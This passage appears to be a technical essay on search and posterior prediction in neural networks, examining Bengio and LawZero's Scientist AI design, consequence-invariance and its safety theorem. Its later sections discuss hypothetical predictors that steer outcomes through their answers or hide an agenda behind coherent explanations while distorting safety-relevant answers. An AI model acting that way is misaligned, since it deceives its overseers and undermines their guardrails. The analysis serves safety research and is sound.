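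For a sequence of actions, the calculation runs backwards from the last step, as minimax does. The value of a position becomes a "soft" maximum over the actions available there:

V = τ log Σ p(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

As the temperature falls, this approaches the value of the best action, and the inference turns into ordinary planning.

The equivalence is exact only if each action has one possible outcome. Suppose the opponent in the small tree chooses between its two replies at random, with equal probability. Move A leads to +0.9 or −0.3, an average of 0.30. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula values A at 0.83, because conditioning on success also makes the lucky reply look likely. Levine notes that this produces risk-seeking behaviour, and corrects it by changing the inference procedure so that the agent cannot assume good luck. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, a 2026 paper, instead gives each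 complete policy a weight based on its expected return, so it averages over the random outcomes before assigning the weight. The error would be larger against an opponent that chooses its best reply, since A would be worth only −0.3.

*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) concludes that planning under uncertainty is a distinct type of inference. Computing an ordinary posterior means summing over everything unknown, and finding the single most probable explanation means maximising over everything unknown. Planning does both, maximising over the agent's choices and averaging over chance events. The types of inference usually substituted for it work well only when chance plays a small part.

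In the derivation, the preference for winning enters at the second step, which treats the variable O as observed even though nobody observed it. Real data contain no such variable, so a network trained to compute posteriors from real data does not acquire a preference merely because planning can take the same mathematical form. The equivalence suggests that similar internal machinery could serve both tasks, but not that training will produce it, so the likelihood of internal search is roughly unchanged.

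### What visit counts measure

The visit counts that AlphaZero's search produces come close to the same formula. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the visit shares track the distribution y that maximises

Σ q(a) y(a) − λ KL[π ‖ y], with λ = c√N / (m + N)

Here π is the network's distribution over moves before the search, q(a) the value that the search has found for each move, N the number of simulations, m the number of legal moves and c the exploration constant. The first term favours high-valued moves, and the second penalises departures from π. The solution is

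y(a) = λ π(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the two distributions in the KL term changed places, the solution would be exactly the prior times exp(value/λ).

With 100 simulations and c = 1, λ is 0.098. If A's value is −0.3 and B's is +0.2 throughout the search, the solution gives A 15% of the visits. The exponential formula with the same λ gives A only 2.4%, so visit counts leave more probability on inferior moves. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) interprets the solution as the point where every move has the same total of value and exploration bonus. Both totals are 0.22 here, so neither move is favored for the next visit.

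As the number of simulations grows, λ shrinks and the original network matters less. After 10,000 simulations, A's share falls to 1.6%, although nothing about the game has changed. A visit share depends on how long the search ran, so it is not a degree of belief. Running a posterior sampler for longer, by contrast, gives a better estimate of the same distribution. Grill and colleagues point out that the "prior" in AlphaZero has nothing to do with Bayesian statistics.

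Their result also shows that a network could match the visit counts without growing a tree. It would need good estimates of each move's value and of the earlier network's preferences, which it could combine with a short formula. The result does not establish how the network would estimate the values, so it makes internal search neither more nor less likely. This agrees with the finding that exact sampler draws and simulated pairs share the same optimum.

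### Predicting what a planner will do

Game search and posterior computation overlap when the task is to predict a planner's next move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes finding the best policy for given rewards, and inferring the rewards from observed behaviour, as two queries to the same model. To predict Stockfish's next move in a sharp position, a network needs to work out the result of some of Stockfish's calculations. The ChessBench networks learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations, which is a version of this task.

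A predictor can sometimes predict a player's moves without search. In Nim, for example, the XOR rule gives a perfect player's winning moves. A player who looks only two moves ahead may be harder to predict, because the predictor has to work out which winning moves the player will miss, and the XOR rule does not show this.

Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a program that infers the goals of imperfect planners of this kind. It assumes that an agent searches until it has used up a random budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The program runs this planner for many possible goals and keeps those whose plans fit the observed actions. In one example, an agent uses its first key to get closer to a blue gem and then cannot reach it, but the program still infers that the agent wanted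 the blue gem. The exact posterior is intractable, so the program works with a limited sample of hypotheses. It also brings back discarded goals if later actions make them plausible.

A network can reduce the number of hypotheses such a program has to test. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) simulated a character called Alice, who wants to put two particular blocks together, and another called Bob, who either helps or hinders her without knowing her goal. An observer has to infer Bob's intention from their movements, and there are 90 combinations of goals and intentions. When a network proposed likely goals and an explicit planner tested them, six samples came close to the accuracy of testing all 90. The network's best guess at Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time. A network that predicted Bob's intention directly,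 with no planner, had poor accuracy. It had evidently not learned an adequate substitute for planning, though another design or more training might have produced one.

Predictions of human moves offer a further test, because stronger players presumably calculate more. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added a 50-simulation tree search to networks trained to imitate people. These are the shares of human moves they predicted correctly, at the best search setting for each group:

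| Players | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% |

Adding search to an imitation network improves its predictions of human moves only slightly, though in chess the gains grow with the players' strength. Search that relied too little on the imitation network made predictions worse, since people do not play like engines. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which used a stronger imitation network, the gain was even smaller, with accuracy over all moves rising from 55.7% to 55.9%.

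*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) studied much stronger chess players by training two models on the same data and giving one of them Stockfish's scores for the most likely moves. The scores reduced the prediction loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6% for those above 3000. The reduction was largest, at 41%, where the imitation network's top move failed tactically and the human avoided it. In Go, search made almost no difference for amateurs but reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals, both in games from 2014–15 and in games from 2025. The professionals were therefore probably not just repeating moves they had learned from engines.

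These experiments measure the value of search outside the network. They show that the imitation networks had not fully captured the calculations of strong players, but not how much the networks calculate internally. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined Maia-3, which predicts human moves and takes the player's rating as an input. He removed its attention heads one at a time to see which layers mattered for a given move. For knight forks, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased the average depth of the important heads by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network.

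Two further results are evidence against interpreting this shift as deeper calculation for stronger players. The shift was no larger for a mate in three than for a mate in one. The heads that mattered for blunders also lay deeper at higher ratings, even though the network assigned those blunders lower probabilities. The rating therefore changes where in the network the computation happens, but this doesn't show that the network looks further ahead.

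Questions about planners are still the best reason to expect a posterior network to search internally, at least when the planner calculates a lot and no shortcut predicts its choices. This inference is only moderately strong, because the clearest gains came from explicit search.

### Searching without a goal of one's own

Suppose a network predicts that Stockfish will play B in the small tree by comparing A's value to Stockfish, −0.3, with B's, +0.2. If the player were trying to lose, the same network should make the same comparison and predict A. Training rewards it in both cases for predicting the player's move, regardless of who wins. The network can therefore search over a modelled player's options without having winning as its own goal.

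Choosing outputs for their effects is a different process from computing a posterior. Suppose the player reads the prediction before moving and tends to follow it. A network that chose its output to get move A played could raise A's stated probability. It would be comparing possible answers by their consequences, and the stated probability would no longer be an honest estimate. Bengio and colleagues draw this distinction when they argue that a posterior may contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent.

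A network that predicted Stockfish perfectly would give the same moves as a network that chose moves to win, so predictions of Stockfish's moves alone could not distinguish the two, but predictions of weaker players' moves could. In Litman's experiment, Maia-3's weights stayed the same, but it gave the most likely pawn, knight and rook blunders more than twice as much probability at the lowest rating as at the highest. A network that chose moves to win would not be expected to do this. The result is good evidence that Maia-3's predictions follow the player described in its input, but those predictions had no way to influence a game in the experiment.

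Training a model to act can also make it a worse predictor. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained to be assistants predict arbitrary text worse than the models they started from. They suggest that the assistants follow an implicit blueprint, with certain phrases recurring across many answers to the same prompt. This helps a model write a coherent answer but leaves less probability for other texts that people might have written.

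Internal search, by definition, does not require a preference about the real world, so the lack of such a preference in posterior training makes search neither more nor less likely. Whether a network that has learned to plan on behalf of modelled agents might start to plan for itself is a separate question. A predictor that represents Stockfish's objective already has some of the parts of a mesa-optimizer. Consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, is meant to give it no reason to use those parts to plan for itself.

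People can still turn the predictor into a chess player without changing its weights, by adding a few lines of code that play the move it predicts Stockfish would make. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their guarantees to goals that arise within the predictor, and do not rule out its use as part of an agent.

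## Scientist AI: a predictor trained towards a Bayesian posterior

Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. Its core is a predictor described by Bengio and colleagues. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The design combines a network that can answer in a single forward pass with a slower procedure that averages over hypotheses, much as AlphaZero combines a policy network with a tree search. As with the game programs, the network might learn to carry out the slower procedure internally.

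### The world model and the inference machine

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the first version of the design, which has two neural networks. The world model proposes causal theories that explain the observed data, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the answer's probability averaged over the theories. The researchers expected the theories to be much simpler than the reasoning needed to apply them. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. The inference machine would therefore learn partly from synthetic examples, which the world model can generate in any quantity.

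The inference machine also influences the world model. Scoring a theory requires calculating how probable the theory makes the data. When an exact calculation would take too long, the inference machine estimates this probability, and its estimates tend to be too low for theories that are hard to compute with. For large molecules, the system would therefore come to score approximate chemical theories higher than the equations of quantum physics. Each network affects the other's training, but the inference machine learns from simulated examples in this loop, not from the results of a search.

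The 2025 design also lets the inference machine spend extra time on a question by generating explanations before it answers. Bengio and colleagues described this as refining predictions "along lines similar to Monte-Carlo Tree Search in AlphaGo". Their comparison covers only the added computation at run time and leaves out the step that drives expert iteration, training the network on what the search found.

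### The Predictor and the Explainer

In the 2026 design, a network called the Predictor, written Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a hypothetical example in which someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets the answer 0.05.

Before training, a program labels each record in the dataset either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or as a claim that somebody made. If a website claims that a drug works, the dataset records only that the website made the claim. Q has to estimate whether the drug works.

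A second network, the Explainer, proposes unknowns that might help to explain a record or answer a query. If a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include whether that claim is true among these unknowns. Q supplies all the probabilities. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that the part of the system that generates hypotheses can therefore be held to a lower safety standard than the part that evaluates them.

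### One query answered in two ways

The Predictor can answer directly with one run of the network, or it can average over statements from the Explainer. Bengio and colleagues compare the first method to fast, intuitive thinking and the second to slow, deliberate thinking, and warn that the direct answers may be incoherent.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an example of how the two should agree. Three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. One, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that it will stay open. The Gazette may be a careful source, which is right 85% of the time, or a careless one, which is right 55% of the time. Given all the reports and the sources' past records, the exact probability that the plant will close is 0.307. A perfect Predictor would return this number directly.

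To answer by averaging, the Explainer might propose the statement "The Gazette is a careful source". Q would then estimate three probabilities:

- The Gazette is careful: 0.258 (so it is careless with probability 0.742).
- The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful: 0.114.
- The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless: 0.374.

The law of total probability gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The program can compute this sum exactly because the one unknown has only two possible values. With many unknowns, it would have to sample. If it sampled 100 truth values for the statement about the Gazette and averaged the results, it would typically miss the exact answer by about 0.011.

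This averaging is an explicit search because it generates hypotheses, evaluates them and combines the results. It takes place outside the network, so it does not show how Q produces its direct answer.

### Whether averaged answers train the direct ones

If developers trained Q to give its averaged answers directly, they would create a loop like expert iteration. Bengio and colleagues do not include this step, and mention averaging only as a way to improve answers at run time. They require a loss whose only minimum is the exact posterior, but do not specify the form of the loss. During training, the Explainer proposes statements for Q to evaluate, so that Q can learn about things nobody has observed directly.

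Some parts of the design come closer to such a loop. The loss penalises probabilities that contradict one another. Suppose Q's direct answer about the plant was 0.40, while its other answers averaged to 0.307. A penalty on the difference would push the direct answer down and the average up. In expert iteration, by contrast, the search result stays fixed and only the network's answer moves towards it.

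One optional form of the loss does keep one side fixed. One part fits Q's explanations of past data, and another trains Q's predictions about the future to follow from those explanations. The second part cannot change the explanations, so they act as a teacher for the predictions. This teacher is a set of beliefs about the past, not an average over the Explainer's proposals. The design also allows simulated chains of cause and effect to update Q, which could create a loop like expert iteration, but it does not specify how those chains would become training targets.

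Such a loop would help only if the averages were usually better than the direct answers, as search results usually are in games. Potash tested this on seven frontier language models by asking for a direct answer and, in separate prompts, for the probabilities needed to calculate the average. The average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. Averages of this quality would make poor training targets. A complete Scientist AI might do better, because none of these models was trained as a Predictor and Potash chose the intermediate statements in advance.

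As with network-guided samplers, Q would not need to search internally even if the loop had good averages. Q could also learn to search internally without the loop, since the Sokoban networks learned to plan without a search to imitate.

### Consequence-invariance

A predictor that gains from the effects of its own answers may learn to change the world instead of describing it. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the team's results. The player could try to be accurate by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

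Consequence-invariance is meant to remove this incentive. Training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause, or would probably cause, after release. Developers train Q on a fixed dataset and may not choose between saved versions by measuring their accuracy in use. They may still train Q to forecast the effects of its answers, but only by rewarding agreement with the posterior.

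The formal definition relies on symmetry. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled copy in the same way whenever the relabelling of future events leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. An example is swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a counter moves up or down by one at each step, and Q's published forecast influences the direction. Swapping up and down leaves the setup unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the counter up from +3 must push it down equally hard from −3. It cannot steer the counter to +5 from everywhere, because that would require an upward push from both +3 and −3. It could still steer the counter to 0, which stays the same under the swap, so the protection depends on which symmetries the world has.

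Consequence-invariance allows a network to search internally for better predictions. If Q compared several explanations within a forward pass and this moved its answers closer to the posterior, training would reward the improved accuracy, whatever the answers later caused. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the requirement excludes objectives that optimise for anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning". That restriction applies to the training objective, so the network could still learn to plan as an agent it models would, which it can do without a goal of its own.

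### The safety theorem

Real training stops short of the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues proved a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor at any given step. The theorem assumes that a guardrail checks every answer before release. The guardrail uses Q to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction.

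A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its answers would raise the log odds of the harm by more than a set limit. The exact posterior serves as the judge of how much they would do so. The theorem compares Predictors only with others that have a similar loss, and its bound is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialized networks with similar loss. Training can increase that share by at most a factor of C. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

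The proof is short because it assumes a finite C exists and then multiplies. The bound is useful only if C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose Q is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require it to miss the danger in 100 messages to each. If each error occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

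*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar calculation for Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player has to find 100 good moves, a random policy wins with probability 10^−200. Yet AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned to win, because its training rewarded winning. Dangerous networks could therefore be rare at the start and still be likely after training, if training favoured them. The case for a small C is that we have no reason to expect consequence-invariant training to favour dangerous networks.

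The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries or larger agents built around the Predictor. It also measures safety against the posterior, which may underestimate a danger if the data contain too little evidence of it. Even a guardrail using the exact posterior would have to keep the total risk low because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the risks from many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

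The theorem doesn't depend on whether Q searches internally. A Predictor that compared hypotheses in every forward pass and reported the posterior would not be dangerous, while one that relied entirely on heuristics would be if they led it to underestimate a harm repeatedly. Evidence of planning in chess or Sokoban networks therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is relevant to how large C might be.

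### Trained networks are not random draws

Training can make a very rare kind of network common. A Sokoban network with random weights almost certainly has no mechanism for planning routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found much the same mechanism in all five trained networks they examined. The theorem allows for this effect through C, so it does not assume that trained networks are random draws. But if training can make planning mechanisms so much more common, C might also be large for dangerous Predictors.

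A Predictor that forecasts the behaviour of strategic people may learn general machinery for planning. If the network reused this machinery to pursue a goal of its own, many of its answers could err in the direction that helped the goal. The 10,000 errors in the chatbot example would then have a single cause, so multiplying 10,000 small probabilities would greatly underestimate the risk. Leela's preference for safe moves, which seems to override correct solutions in thousands of puzzles, shows how one cause can produce many similar errors.

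Bengio and colleagues argue that the origin of such an inner optimizer doesn't matter, because it could cause harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, and that this pattern is rare among Predictors with similar loss. Training could favour the pattern only by accident, if dangerous networks happened to differ from others in something training responds to, such as their gradients. They expect the effect of such accidents to grow with the number of independent errors the harm requires. That number is tiny compared with the number of possible queries.

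This reply is less convincing if the errors share a cause. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely changed the loss and a large share of the networks with similar loss made those errors. As a fallback, they point out that a Predictor with enough computation would approach the posterior, which would be safe if the guardrail were adequate. That result doesn't require C to be small, but it doesn't cover networks that are still far from the posterior.

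Their other defence is the Explainer. When Q answers by averaging, the argument consists of written statements, and Q must assign each one a probability. A hidden agenda should therefore appear in the statements or make the probabilities inconsistent. Direct answers do not go through this check. Bengio and colleagues accept that an optimizer in Q's weights might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety.

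Bengio and colleagues also argued in the 2025 paper that a network with limited computation would make worse predictions if it used some of that computation for a secret plan. The loss of accuracy would be smaller if the network already had planning machinery for predicting people, since it would not have to learn a second planner.

After Bengio's talk, someone in the audience asked whether an AI that predicts agents well is itself capable of agency. He answered that developers can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, but that this remains under their control. His answer covers developers who use this capability deliberately, but not a network that starts to use it without being asked.

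The rarity of dangerous networks among random ones would be much less reassuring if training started from an existing frontier model, which might already have general planning machinery. The 2026 design calls for a Predictor trained from scratch, but the short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail.

The objection identifies a gap in the argument for a small C, but it does not show that a Predictor would become dangerous. None of the chess or Sokoban networks used its planning for a goal unrelated to its training.

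### What to measure on a trained Predictor

Researchers could start by comparing the accuracy of direct and averaged answers throughout training. If the direct answers became as accurate as the averages on new and harder queries, Q would have learned to match the slow procedure in one pass. It might have done so by internal search or by a shortcut, and either could also explain how well searchless chess networks play.

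Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell these apart. In the textile example, they could look for separate representations of the three probabilities used in the average, then alter them while Q answers directly. Raising the probability that the Gazette is careful from 0.258 to 0.5 should lower the answer from 0.307 to 0.244. Raising the probability of closure if the Gazette is careless from 0.374 to 0.5 should instead raise the answer to 0.40. If both interventions had the predicted effects across many queries, that would be good evidence that the network weighs alternative hypotheses. Researchers could also test for reuse by checking whether the components that predict a planner's moves affect answers about harm where no planner is involved.

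The theorem needs different tests. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. They also suggest testing whether gradients or other quantities that guide training can be used to identify dangerous ones. If so, that would indicate a large C.

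Nobody appears to have published such measurements on a trained Predictor. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the system was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In November, Be Giant still described the system as under development.

The closest published results come from ordinary language models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compares their probability distributions with exact Bayesian calculations, and researchers could run the same comparison on a Predictor. In Potash's tests, the direct and averaged answers differed on average by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37 in log odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. In four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, part of the gap persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

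These results do not show what happens in a forward pass, because the models wrote an average of between 400 and 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer.
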